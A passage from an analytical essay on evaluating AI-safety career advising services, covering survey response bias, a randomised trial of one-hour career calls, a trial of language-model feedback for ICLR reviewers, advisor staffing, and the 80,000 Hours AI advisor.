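| 80,000 Hours, undated | Changing plans to something higher impact | Not published | Not published | 76% said they had |
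| Arkose, 2023–2025 | Effect of the call on involvement in AI safety | Straight after the call | 52% of 311 people | 78% said it sped them up |
| Arkose, early follow-up | Actions taken because of the call | Six months later | 12 people | 5 applied for jobs, 3 did new research |
| Gates's interviews | Lasting effect on beliefs, new actions at work | Five to six months later | 82 of the 86 people contacted | 51% and 15% |

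### Ratings from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours held over four times as many calls in 2024 as in 2020, but its average usefulness rating never moved by more than 0.15 over those years. This is mildly reassuring, because call quality can easily slip when a team grows quickly. The average was highest in 2024, at 6.03, up from 5.91 the year before. If half the callers answered and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1, chance alone would rarely change the average by more than about 0.1, so the rise may be real. Even a real rise could have come from choosing applicants who were easier to help.

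An average score near 6 can include many lukewarm callers. In the 2019 interview that Vaidehi excerpted, Hutchinson said the team usually sent everyone a feedback form after the call, and that about 65% gave a 6 or a 7. That means about a third gave 5 or less. She called the result relatively good but wanted it to be better.

Usefulness ratings also don't measure whether a call changed someone's career. A caller might give a 7 to a pleasant conversation that confirmed their plan and a 4 to one that exposed a serious problem with it.

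The 76% figure seems closer to what a funder or a newcomer would want to know. But 80,000 Hours gives it on its advising page as a share of "the thousands of people we've advised", with no date, question or response rate, and does not seem to have published these elsewhere. The sentence also leaves out whether people changed their plans because of the call, so someone who was already leaving a bank for a safety organisation could truthfully say they had changed their plans. People can also easily change their plans on the day of a call and then change them back when their first application fails.

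### The people who did not answer

Arkose's response rate makes it possible to calculate how much the missing answers could matter. If a fraction r of users answer, and a fraction p of those say yes, then the share of all users who would have said yes is between

rp and rp + (1 − r).

Of Arkose's callers, 52% answered the question, and 78% of those reported a speed-up. The share among all callers would be 41% if every non-respondent would have said no, and 89% if every one would have said yes. Both extremes are unlikely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to say yes, the share would be about 59%.

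The two limits are 48 points apart because 48% of callers did not answer. Holding more calls would not narrow the gap unless a larger share of people replied. The limits for 80,000 Hours can't be calculated without a response rate. If 90% of advisees had answered, the 76% could represent anything from 68% to 78% of all advisees. If half had answered, the range would be 38% to 88%.

Some people who don't respond to a follow-up survey may still have found the help useful. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours reports that people who had changed their plans because of its work were much more likely to fill in its impact survey if they subscribed to its newsletter. Some of the people it helped most may never have seen the survey.

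This problem is much smaller for Gates's interviews, because Gates sent reminders and 82 of the 86 people contacted (95%) replied. If 51% of the 82 reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, the figure for all 86 is between 49% and 53%. Including the 11 interviewees whom Gates did not contact widens the range to between 43% and 59%, which is still much narrower than Arkose's.

These ranges correct only for missing answers. At least 41% of Arkose's callers would have said that the call sped them up if all of them had answered, but the share it actually sped up could be lower.

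### Answers given on the day

Arkose asked people how much they thought the call would change their involvement in AI safety work. The 78% is therefore a forecast. Callers made it just after agreeing on next steps, before they had to fit those steps around a job.

Most respondents expected a small change. After 161 calls, 86 people had answered. Of these, 53 expected to move up to 3 months faster, 12 expected to move 3 to 12 months faster and 3 expected a significant change of direction. Using the midpoint of each range and leaving out the last 3 people gives an average gain of about two months per respondent, or about one month per call if non-respondents gained nothing. This estimate is imprecise because more than half of the total gain comes from the 12 people whose answers could mean anything from 3 to 12 months.

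The six-month follow-up asked what people had done since their calls. When Arkose had held 223 calls, 12 people had returned the form. Five had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. With so few answers, the true share of job applicants among people like these could be anywhere from about 15% to 72% by chance alone. Arkose did not say how many people it had sent the form to, so the missing answers could distort the results even more. In a later fundraising appeal, Arkose said the form showed that people took a variety of concrete actions after their calls.

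Arkose also checked on its introductions after six weeks. Of 14 people who gave feedback, 9 had spoken to the person Arkose had introduced them to, and all 9 called the connection valuable or extremely valuable. Asking whether they had spoken was useful because the question is easy to answer honestly and five introductions had not yet led to a conversation.

Answers given on the day do seem to partly predict what people report later. Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. That share is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. Those who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs months later (a correlation of 0.49), and nobody who said no reported taking a new action at work. Gates looked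 at many correlations, but this one was strong enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Politeness is a more likely explanation, because both answers went to the same interviewer and a person inclined to please would say yes both times.

None of the people who later took a new action had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment research, so stated interest was a poor predictor of who would act.

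Callers have particular reasons to give kind feedback on advising. The call is free, and the advisor has usually spent most of an hour on their problems. They may also hope for an introduction or a recommendation later. An anonymous form would reduce this pressure, but the service could not then match answers to what callers said beforehand.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose an engineer hears about a fellowship on a call, applies that week and gets in. Six months later she says she would never have applied without the call. She may be right, or a colleague may have been about to tell her about the fellowship. She remembers the call, but she has no way of knowing what would have happened without it.

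In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours described some of the most valuable career changes it believed it had caused, through its website and other work as well as calls. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the funder Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people concerned and asked in more detail what they would have done without the organisation. Some gave it a much smaller role than the review had. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on tracked career changes by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours re-examined its own records, five of the changes in its top category no longer met the standard.

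This doesn't justify halving every self-reported figure. 80,000 Hours had picked out its most impressive cases, and the largest claims tend to be the most exaggerated. Cotra was also an outsider and questioned people more thoroughly, so it is hard to tell whether they had been polite the first time or had just not thought very hard.

80,000 Hours concluded that it had been most overoptimistic about its effect on people who already had ties to effective altruism, since the movement often helps its members change careers anyway. This is relevant to Arkose, whose callers fell into two groups. About 62% of its calls came from emails to researchers, and Arkose judged that 46% of the people on those calls had no prior knowledge of AI safety. If one of these newcomers starts a safety project two months later, the call probably contributed. Most of the other callers knew more about the field, and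 some came through MATS or 80,000 Hours. They might have started a project at about the same time without Arkose. Arkose does not seem to have published separate results for the two groups.

Callers are also unlikely to account for what they lose when advice speeds up a career change. A researcher who leaves a company three months early loses three months of experience there. 80,000 Hours admitted that it had not properly allowed for this when it valued such changes.

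### Testimonials and known career changes

Some of the best-known people in the field speak well of advising. Ethan Perez, a research scientist at Anthropic, found the 80,000 Hours team's advice more insightful than most of what he got from Google, his own reflection, or his usual peers and mentors. Rosie Campbell says she found a job as assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, "as a direct result of advising". Her account is specific enough to check, and it shows that a call can lead to a job in alignment, which a survey average can't show or explain.

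Readers can't work out a success rate from these testimonials, because the service chooses which ones to print. Ten glowing accounts could come from 20 calls or 5,000. 80,000 Hours (2014) counted thirty very positive testimonials in an early survey and took them as "a strong show of support", which is fair, but it would also have needed to count the unhappy users to judge how typical they were. The employer logos on the advising page show where some advisees work now, but some of those people may have worked there before they called.

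A service that follows up every lead can establish a minimum for how many callers took jobs because of their calls. If it confirms 20 such cases among 1,000 callers, the true rate is at least 2%, and it may be much higher because people take jobs without telling anyone. Arkose chose not to publish individual successes because it was cautious about its callers' privacy.

Surveys of the wider community have a similar problem. In the 2024 EA Survey, 34% of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact. People who left effective altruism because of a rejection or a bad call probably did not take the survey, and the question covered the podcast and website as well as advising.

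Advising services rarely feature bad outcomes on the front page of their websites, and these outcomes can take years to emerge. In a call before 2019, an 80,000 Hours advisor was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The caller published the research to advance their career, and later regretted it because it might help somebody develop a dangerous technology. The caller could easily have rated the call a 7 on the day. Arkose offered to share examples of people who had found its calls unhelpful with anyone who asked, and said it thought such cases were rare.

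### A more informative survey

The main improvement would be to ask people what they expect to do before the call changes it. At 80,000 Hours, a few extra questions in the preparation document would be little trouble. A service could use these:

1. Before the call, which jobs, programmes and grants are you considering, and how likely are you to apply for each in the next six months if the call is cancelled? How many hours a week do you spend on alignment now?
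2. The day after, did you hear about anything that wasn't on your list? Was any of the advice wrong or unhelpful?
3. Six months later, what have you applied for, what are you working on, and for how many hours a week? Where did you first hear about each thing you applied for? Do you regret anything you did because of the call?

Callers can answer all of these questions without estimating how many months they gained. If the engineer had already listed the fellowship at 80%, the call can't have had much effect on whether she applied. If she hadn't listed it, her later claim that the call made the difference is much more believable.

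The forecasts can also be added together to predict a total. Suppose 200 callers give themselves an average 30% chance of applying for a fellowship, which predicts 60 applications. If 84 apply, the extra 24 may be due to the calls. But people also misjudge how much they will get done. If they normally do only two thirds of what they predict, the 84 should be compared with 40, not 60. Only a control group could show how many would have applied without the calls.

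Someone other than the advisor should send the forms and promise that the answers won't affect any further help. For people who don't reply, the service can look up public profiles. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* used LinkedIn to compare participants' jobs at application with their jobs 7.5 to 13 months later. Profiles miss unpaid research and failed applications, so reminders are still worth sending. If 180 of the 200 callers replied, the highest and lowest possible results would be 10 percentage points apart.

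## Randomised trials of brief advice and feedback

Callers can't know how they would have fared without the call, but a randomised trial can estimate this for a group. The service randomly chooses who gets help, follows everyone and compares the two groups. Because the choice is random, the groups should start out alike in ambition, savings and contacts, apart from chance differences that shrink as the trial grows. The result is an average, so a trial might show that calls lead ten more people in every hundred to apply for a fellowship, but not whether a particular engineer would have applied anyway.

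No alignment service seems to have published a randomised trial of brief advice or feedback. The closest trial comes from Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work reducing the suffering of farmed animals. Its calls lasted about an hour and were similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours.

### One hour of career advice

Animal Advocacy Careers received 134 applications for a call. It invited 68 of them, chosen at random, and 62 had their call. The other 66 applicants got an email apologising that the charity couldn't offer them one. Everyone was due to fill in a second survey six months after applying. The charity had registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. It had two staff around that time, the equivalent of 1.6 full-time workers, so even a very small service can run a trial.

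The survey covered four outcomes:

| Outcome | Examples of what the survey covered | Invited group compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | Which problems matter most, inclination towards effective altruism | No effect found |
| Career plans | Changes in plans for study, internships, jobs and the long term | Higher, but not statistically significant |
| Career-related behaviour | New roles, applications, joining a directory of advocates | 1.05 points higher |
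| Expected impact | Whether career changes had altered the good people expected to do | 0.48 points higher |

Compared with the controls, about one more in every ten invited people had a new role that they thought would help them do more for animals. The difference was similar for joining the directory, having several in-depth conversations about their careers, and substantially changing how much they gave or volunteered. Two more in ten had changed which nonprofits they supported. The rise in expected impact was equivalent to a quarter of the invited people moving up one step on the scale, for example from "no change or very similar impact" to "somewhat higher impact".

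One extra new role for every ten calls would be an excellent result for about 20 hours of staff time. But the charity warns against taking the individual items literally, because few of those differences were statistically significant, meaning large enough that chance was an unlikely explanation. Even if everyone had answered, and 20% of the controls and 30% of the invited group had found new roles, the true effect in groups this small could still be anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 25.

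The charity was slightly disappointed by the lack of effect on attitudes, but this fits how advisors describe their work. People who apply for a career call have usually already decided that the problem matters, but they may not know which jobs exist. They can apply for a better job without changing their minds about anything else.

The trial compares people who were invited to a call with people who received an apology email refusing them one. The email may have discouraged some of the controls, and if so, part of the difference is harm to them rather than help to the people invited. Some controls may also have found advice elsewhere, which would make the calls look less useful than they were. Refusal is the right comparison for an advisor deciding whether to accept one more applicant, but a funder deciding whether the service should exist needs to know what would happen if nobody were invited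 or refused.

### Missing answers again

Many people never filled in the second survey, and the share was larger among the controls. This differential attrition can undo the benefit of randomising, and there were signs that it had done so here. According to a commenter who had discussed the study with the charity, the people who remained in the two groups differed in traits recorded before anyone had a call. The commenter doubted that anyone could be confident the calls had an effect.

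Even the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Controls who answer a charity that turned them down may be unusually committed or have good news to report, and either would make the calls look worse. Invited people who have done nothing since their call might answer out of gratitude, which would also make the calls look worse, or stay silent out of embarrassment, which would make them look better.

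An invented example shows how much unequal response rates can matter. Suppose 55 of the 68 invited people answer and 22 of them (40%) have a new role, while 40 of the 66 controls answer and 12 of them (30%) have one. The calls seem to add 10 points, but 81% of the invited group answered and only 61% of the controls did. At the controls' rate, about 41 invited people would have answered, so perhaps 14 did so only because they had been offered a call, and nobody can tell which 14. If all of them had new roles, a fair comparison would leave the invited group with 8 of 41 (20%), and the calls would seem to have done harm. If none of them did, it would leave 22 of 41 (54%), a gain of 24 points. This range assumes that an invitation never made anyone less likely to answer.

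The comparison of LinkedIn profiles was the charity's only measure that didn't depend on people's answers, so nobody could skew it by ignoring a survey or being polite. The charity called the results promising, but said the method was subjective and the follow-up period was probably too short for most people to put new plans into practice. The commenter wanted later follow-ups to use an outside rater who didn't know which group each person was in, and suggested paying people well to answer. Paying 134 people $50 each would cost $6,700, which seems cheap compared with the 15 weeks of work the charity put into setting up and running the calls.

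Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, then reanalysed the survey data with different methods. It found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The charity ran further analyses and felt somewhat reassured that the calls had caused the differences. The two organisations roughly agree on the size of the differences but disagree about how easily something else could explain them.

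A trial of 134 people was always likely to fall short of statistical significance. Even if everyone had answered, it could reliably detect only an effect of about half a standard deviation, and the effects of careers guidance may well be smaller. Charity Entrepreneurship's 2023 review of the charity, *Charity evaluation Animal Advocacy Careers*, cites a meta-analysis of nine studies of school students, with 1,433 participants. After receiving guidance, students scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than others on career-related skills, knowledge and beliefs. If one-hour calls worked equally well, a trial of this size with no missing answers would still miss the effect about one time in three. The failure to reach significance is therefore weak evidence that the calls did nothing.

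The positive results deserve the same caution. In a small trial, an estimate usually has to be large to look convincing, so the estimates that do look convincing tend to be too high. The charity had predicted better results than it got, though it later thought it had made those predictions without working out what the scores would mean.

### Calls compared with a course

Over roughly the same period, the charity ran a matching trial of a nine-week online course, with 321 applicants. The two trials attracted different people, so they are a poor guide to which service works better, though they are more useful for comparing costs.

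| | One-hour call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time to set up and run | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Staff time for each extra participant | About 2 hours | Almost none |
| Participant's own time | About 1 hour | About 10 hours |

The two hours include preparation and follow-up, so advising 1,000 more people would take about 2,000 hours, or a year's work for one person. Another 1,000 course users would add almost nothing to the staff's workload. If participants' time counts too, a call takes about three hours in total and a completed course about ten, although most people who enrolled did not finish. A newcomer who needs one fact or one introduction would waste most of those ten hours.

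The charity guessed at the time that the course was slightly more cost-effective than the calls, but its own later figures suggest the opposite. By late 2023, the calls had cost $3,056 per adjusted placement and the course $6,335. Charity Entrepreneurship, the incubator that launched the charity, reproduced these figures in its review. An adjusted placement is a new job in the field, counted for less if the person would probably have got it anyway or if the job is less important. To estimate these adjustments, the charity interviews people who have found jobs, and two people score each case.

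Most of the gap comes from those adjustments. The course started with more placements than the calls (31.9 against 22.1), but the adjustments reduced these to 8.4 for the course and 14.6 for the calls. The calls may really have made more difference to each person. People may also give more credit to an advisor they remember than to a web page, and the interviews have no control group to correct for that. Later figures have the same limitation. In a comment under *Why you should apply for career advising*, someone from the charity reported 100 individual calls in 2024 and 8 career changes so far, and thought the charity had played a notable part in them.

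### From animal advocacy to alignment

The trial is most useful to alignment services as evidence about the parts of advising that are common to any field, such as pointing out an unfamiliar job or prompting someone to apply for it. Many of the charity's callers already knew effective altruism well, and 80,000 Hours expects the same of its own callers. Both groups are looking for work in a small field, where they may not have heard of many of the employers.

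The jobs are less alike. Animal charities surveyed by Animal Advocacy Careers reported the most trouble filling senior management, fundraising, and policy or legal posts. An experienced fundraiser can move from a hospital to an animal charity in a few months, but a software engineer who wants to do alignment research may need a year of practice first. A survey after six months would therefore find fewer new jobs even if the call had been just as useful. The trial also did not measure whether anyone's work improved, which is what a newcomer with a doubtful experiment needs.

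Some of the behaviour that raised the invited group's score has little to do with research careers either. The item with the largest difference was which nonprofits people gave money or time to. An alignment service would do better to count applications, finished projects and hours of research than to use the same survey.

Competition for places is another problem, and a larger trial wouldn't remove it. Suppose a call leads someone to apply to MATS, and they get in. The trial counts one success, but MATS has limited places, so another applicant probably lost one. The field gains only the difference between what the two people would contribute. If the person who lost out was in the control group, the trial counts the same place twice, once as a gain for the advised group and once as a loss for the controls.

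Animal Advocacy Careers allows for this when it estimates the monetary value of its placements. It assumes that each person it places is at least 10% better than the next-best candidate, earns $50,000 a year and stays for 7.5 years, which gives 0.1 × $50,000 × 7.5 = $37,500. All three numbers are debatable, but it is right to compare each person with the next-best candidate. The difference could be quite small for fellowships with twenty applicants per place. It could be larger for senior supervisors, because organisations struggle to find any suitable candidate.

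The charity's impression, based partly on an internal analysis of its data, was that the people who gain most are keen to help animals and already taking steps to do so, but don't yet know much about effective altruism. It also thought experienced professionals with scarce skills were promising. This impression fits the student-aid experiment, in which the best candidates for a reminder were in the middle. It fits less well with how 80,000 Hours chooses callers, since 80,000 Hours is much more likely to accept people who have already engaged with its material. Those people may be easier to advise, but they may also have less to learn from a call.

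An alignment service could test this with a larger trial. Suppose 20% of borderline applicants would start a relevant job or fellowship within a year without a call, and 30% would with one. A trial would need about 290 people in each group, more than four times as many as the charity had, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 100 in each group, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 18 percentage points. At its 2024 pace, 80,000 Hours holds 290 calls in about eleven weeks. If it chose at random among borderline applicants, it could run the trial without turning away more people than it does now.

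### Machine feedback for reviewers

Feedback on research writing has been tested in a much larger trial, though the feedback went to reviewers rather than authors. ICLR, one of the machine-learning conferences from which Arkose drew its invitations, received 11,603 papers in 2025, each with about four reviewers. Authors at such conferences often complain of reviews that call a paper "not novel" without explaining why. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could get reviewers to write better reviews.

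The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. This made about half of the 44,831 reviews eligible. An hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, the system posted comments that only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments.

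The system's job was to ask for detail where a criticism was vague, point out passages of the paper that already answered a question, and flag rude remarks. It used the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far weaker model than those available in late 2026. Two copies of the model wrote suggestions independently, and a third merged the two lists. A fourth removed mistakes and petty complaints, and a fifth formatted the result. The system then checked, among other things, that each set of comments was constructive and didn't just repeat what the reviewer had written. It never posted comments that failed twice. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

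Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the controls. This comparison omits 3,521 eligible reviews that got no feedback, mostly because they were already good enough, so it slightly overstates the effect. If reviewers revised those as often as they revised the controls, the rate for all eligible reviews was about 24%; if they revised none, it was about 22%. The system therefore raised the share of revised reviews by 13 to 15 percentage points, rather than 17. At 50 cents for each eligible review, each extra revision cost about $4.

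| | Controls | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of a review before authors saw it | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's answer to that reply | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the discussion | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The growth in length looks small because most reviewers in the feedback group changed nothing. As the researchers note in their summary for the conference's blog, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, including people who ignored the feedback can dilute the effect. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. But they had chosen to revise, and people who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to do so, so the 80 words partly reflect the kind of reviewer who revises. The 14-word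 difference between the two randomised groups is a safer estimate of the effect of giving feedback.

### Better text and better research

The trial clearly shows that the feedback changed what reviewers wrote. It is less clear whether the changes were improvements, and the examples Thakkar and colleagues give are of mixed quality.

In the best one, a reviewer objected that some theorems relied on a strong assumption. Asked why that mattered, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that did without it and suggested what the authors could add. Another reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on too few visual tasks. The system offered two sample questions to make the complaint more useful, and the reviewer added both word for word. The authors got a clearer request, but the reviewer may not have thought any further about the problem.

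A third reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked for results on Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The new question is more specific, but it gives the authors another experiment to run when they could have expected the reviewer to acknowledge missing the Llama 2 results.

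To measure quality, Thakkar and colleagues asked two AI researchers to compare the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. The two preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure applies only to people who took the advice, not to everyone who got it. Overall, reviewers adopted fewer than one in five of the system's suggestions. The revised reviews also tended to be longer, which may explain some of the preference, since the paper cites another study in which length strongly biased people's ratings of peer reviews.

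There is even less evidence about the research itself. The feedback group's acceptance rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 3,850 papers in the control group and twice as many in the feedback group, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to about 3 points. Acceptance is also a poor measure of whether a paper's conclusions are right. In an experiment at the 2014 NeurIPS conference, two committees independently judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Reply length isn't much better, since authors write more both when a review is useful and when it is wrong.

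The system also rarely made the most helpful kind of comment, which was telling a reviewer that they had misread the paper. To prevent invented mistakes, the researchers allowed such comments only when the system was certain and could quote the passage. Nearly all of its suggestions asked for clearer or more specific criticism, which is closer to the work of a forum editor than a specialist. A newer model could probably find more of the misreadings, but this trial can't show how many.

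People who comment on newcomers' work are best placed to use these results. Two beginners who swap drafts, or a volunteer who reads research plans, often write comments like "I'm not convinced by the second experiment". A model can prompt the commenter to name the other explanation they have in mind before the author sees the comment. Liora's *Can AI Fix Peer Review?* reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the software is public, so a forum or a programme could try the same thing with little work.

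### Machine feedback for authors

The evidence on giving machine feedback directly to authors is weaker because it comes mostly from asking them whether they liked it. Thakkar and colleagues describe a survey in which 308 researchers at 110 institutions received comments on their own papers from GPT-4. About 57% found the comments helpful, and 82% thought them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers, which is a low bar because some human reviews are very short. Another group then built a system that combines several models and cut the share of generic comments from 60% to 29%. This should save authors time, although specific comments can still be wrong.

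Authors are also poor judges of feedback on the points where they need it most. In the probe experiment described earlier, the authors didn't realise that their two probes might share the same weakness. They would probably have approved of a model that tidied their paragraph and praised the second probe, and they might have given a lower rating to one that told them to mark 200 answers by hand. Justis complains that models invent objections to muddled drafts, so there is also the opposite risk that an author spends a week answering an objection no specialist would raise.

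A trial could separate these possibilities by using research plans instead of finished papers. A programme that receives several hundred plans could send machine comments to a random half of the authors before they start work. It could record how much each plan changed and what the author thought of the comments. Three months later, a specialist who didn't know which authors had received comments would check whether each experiment could support its conclusion. If 30% of projects normally have a serious flaw and the comments halve that, about 120 plans in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group whose plans go to a human reviewer would show whether the reviewer catches more flaws, and whether catching them is worth an hour of expert time per plan.

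### Human and machine career advice

Addison and colleagues report that users of the 80,000 Hours AI advisor, a language model that gives career advice, rated it 6.0 out of 7 on average across 911 responses. Callers gave the human advisors almost the same score in 2024. These scores can't show that the two services are equally useful, because the rating question appears only after the AI advisor's fourth message, which leaves out people who gave up sooner, and the human advisors see a selected group of callers. If the services were equally useful, there would be little reason to make most newcomers apply for a call.

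*AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya*, a trial registered with the AEA RCT Registry, compares guidance from a person, from an AI system and from both together. It has about 4,000 jobseekers in coastal Kenya, roughly 30 times as many people as Animal Advocacy Careers had. The researchers also randomise whether the AI system stops after recommending an occupation or goes on to persuade people and help them act. This separates two ways a call might help, telling people about an option and getting them to pursue it. If most of the benefit comes from persuasion and help with acting, an advisor might do more for a caller who already knows about a fellowship by staying on the line while they start the application than by suggesting three others.

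## Staffing, money and closures

By early 2026, 80,000 Hours had 50 staff, but only four advisors had been holding its calls. The organization wrote in its update for late 2025 that the four were aiming for roughly 300 calls in the following quarter, or about six a week each.

A May 2026 job advert from 80,000 Hours describes a faster pace of 10 to 12 calls a week per advisor. After holidays, an advisor works about 45 weeks a year, so four advisors at that pace would hold 450 to 540 calls a quarter. The organisation does not seem to have explained the difference. The advert may describe a week without leave, hiring or large projects, and the team spent part of late 2025 assessing candidates for its own jobs.

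Calls also create a lot of work outside the conversation. In Hoskin's *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, a discussion from 2023, one advisor estimated that each caller took 2.25 hours of focused time, including preparation, notes, introductions and later emails, so 11 callers a week would take about 25 hours. A full-time advisor then held about 400 calls a year, which at that rate took 900 hours, less than half of a 2,000-hour working year. Advisors spent the rest following the field and its job market, learning, and running the service. Emails also build up because past callers could write back with new questions, and one advisor with less than a year in the job had already spoken to more than 200 people.

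### Four ways to staff a service

| | Salaried advisors (80,000 Hours) | Volunteers (AI Safety Quest) | Contract editor (LessWrong) | Researchers' spare time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Broad knowledge; new recruits should also know one field deeply | Typically not experts | About ten years of editing | Research experience, often in one area |
| Training | Trial calls and comments on recordings | Provided by the organisation | None described | None |
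| Output | About 75 calls per advisor per quarter | 1 to 4 half-hour calls a week each | 32 drafts in April 2022 | From a few meetings to about 100 people |
| Published cost | Salaries of about $121,000 to $205,000 | Unpaid | Paid, rate not published | Unpaid |
| If one person leaves | Fewer calls until a replacement starts | Other volunteers can take the calls | The service stops until the forum finds another editor | The offer ends |

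80,000 Hours trains advisors partly through feedback on their calls. It records most calls, with the caller's permission, and advisors share many of the recordings with colleagues for comment. Alex Lawsen, who managed the advisors until 2023, estimated having given detailed feedback on more than 100 calls. Lawsen handed over some duties before leaving and kept commenting on calls as a volunteer. The service has continued despite a lot of turnover among advisors. Of the five who took part in the 2023 discussion, only Sudhanshu Kasewa was still on the 80,000 Hours advising page in September 2026, although Huon Porteous had moved up to run the career services team.

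An AI Safety Quest volunteer who completes the six-month commitment gives at least 78 hours and holds between 26 and 104 calls. If training took ten hours, it would use about an eighth of that minimum. Callers need general knowledge of the field more than a particular volunteer, so the group can lose a volunteer without much trouble, though losing the person who recruits and trains volunteers would be worse.

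Volunteers cost little, but someone usually has to organise them. A donation page for AI Safety Quest shows $5,100 raised. AISafety.com, the directory that lists these services, also depends on volunteers. According to its *About us* page, it has one full-time and one part-time employee and runs on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

A contractor suits a service with modest demand, since a forum may need only a week or two of editing each month. Justis writes that he edits drafts for the money and because he enjoys it. In May 2025 he was the editor for both LessWrong and the EA Forum, so if he had left, both would have been without an editor.

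Researchers who volunteer their time often know the most about experiments, but nobody checks their advice or replaces them when they get busy. Arkose used volunteers sparingly, introducing people to them after a call. Nine experts gave Arkose feedback after speaking to somebody it had introduced, and seven were positive.

### Why advisors are hard to hire

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours calls staffing the main limit on how much its advising can grow, and gives this as one reason for automating parts of the service. Money was less of a problem. The organisation wasn't raising funds at the time, and its *Financial accounts* show an income of $12.7 million in 2024 and spending of $10.4 million. It spent $2.8 million of that on marketing, enough to pay for about a dozen more advisors.

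80,000 Hours had been trying to hire advisors for years. In a 2022 advert, it said it planned to double its team of advisors within a year. It had five in September 2023 and four at the end of 2025. The head of the team wrote in the advert that the job was difficult to fill because it isn't a traditional career path. Alignment careers advising isn't an established profession, so the team has hired people from other fields, including a maths teacher, a corporate lawyer, a doctor and an investment analyst. 80,000 Hours' *Expression of Interest*, an open call for future advisors, says that coaching experience isn't necessary.

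Knowledge of the field has become more important for advisors. Porteous once described advising as a job for generalists and said that a lack of experience in a priority area didn't rule anyone out. According to the 2026 advert, advisors should know at least one area well enough for a specialist to take them seriously. Pay has also risen. In 2022, someone with five years' relevant experience would have started on about £65,000 in London. The 2026 range there is £105,000 to £125,000, and in San Francisco it goes up to $205,000.

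People who know an area that well can often get a job working in it. Arkose had the same difficulty when it considered hiring a second person to hold calls. It thought good calls required a technical understanding of the safety literature, and that people with it were in high demand. John Teichman's interviews with hiring managers found that research organisations were short of the same people. An advisor also has to enjoy talking to strangers about their careers all week, which many good researchers would not. Researchers who do take the job give up most of their own research, and their practical knowledge starts to go out of date.

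Hiring is also slow. For an earlier round, Porteous described a screening call, a work test of two to four hours, an interview and a trial of two to five days. The team offered the trial only to candidates it thought at least 50% likely to get the job. Three multi-day assessments in late 2025 had led to one new advisor by the time of the update. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours still called staff capacity one of its biggest bottlenecks. A commenter asked why it hadn't grown faster. The reasons given in reply were an overly cautious approach to hiring, several changes of chief executive and the senior staff time that recruitment takes. The organisation now thinks it probably should have grown earlier.

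### AdvisorBot and group workshops

Asked in 2023 why the team had no chatbot, one advisor replied that it would fail a cost-benefit test "pretty badly", because invented or bad advice could damage the organisation's reputation and anyone who wanted a robot advisor could ask ChatGPT to act as one. Kasewa was already keen on the idea of a chatbot. By late 2025 the team had released a beta version of AdvisorBot, which helped people prepare for calls, explore jobs and get career advice. By September 2026, the advising page offered this AI advisor ahead of the human ones.

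The September version runs on Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic, with instructions and background information that 80,000 Hours supplies. It can search the organisation's job board, remember a user's plans and send emails about deadlines. Users can also choose to share their details with the headhunting team, which looks for candidates for employers. Addison and colleagues tested it on imaginary users who correctly suspected that a job was beyond them for now, to check that it didn't offer empty encouragement. Addison warns that its answers are sometimes poorly calibrated and suggests discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

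Beyond the average rating of 6.0 out of 7, the team does not seem to have published results, such as how many people have used AdvisorBot or whether any of them found a job through it. AdvisorBot could help advisors even if it never replaced a call. If it saved them half an hour of the 2.25 hours they spend on each caller, they could see 29% more people.

A commenter on *AI Uplift for Careers* suggested using what the AI advisor learns about people to decide who should speak to a human. This would give 80,000 Hours much more information than a ten-minute form. It would also favour applicants willing to tell a chatbot about their lives, so the form would have to remain an option.

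In 2025, the headhunting team used language models to cut the staff time for a search from 2–5 hours to as little as 5 minutes. But by the end of the year it was putting more effort into searches run by people with AI assistance, because it thought a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. The same could be true of career advice for senior people, whose situations are unusual and whose choices matter a lot.

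Probably Good, another free careers service, is expanding its human advising. In 2025 it brought back individual calls for people at any career stage (*Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service*). That November, its *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025) reported that capacity had roughly doubled since the relaunch. It gave no number of advisors or calls, so the increase might be only one extra person.

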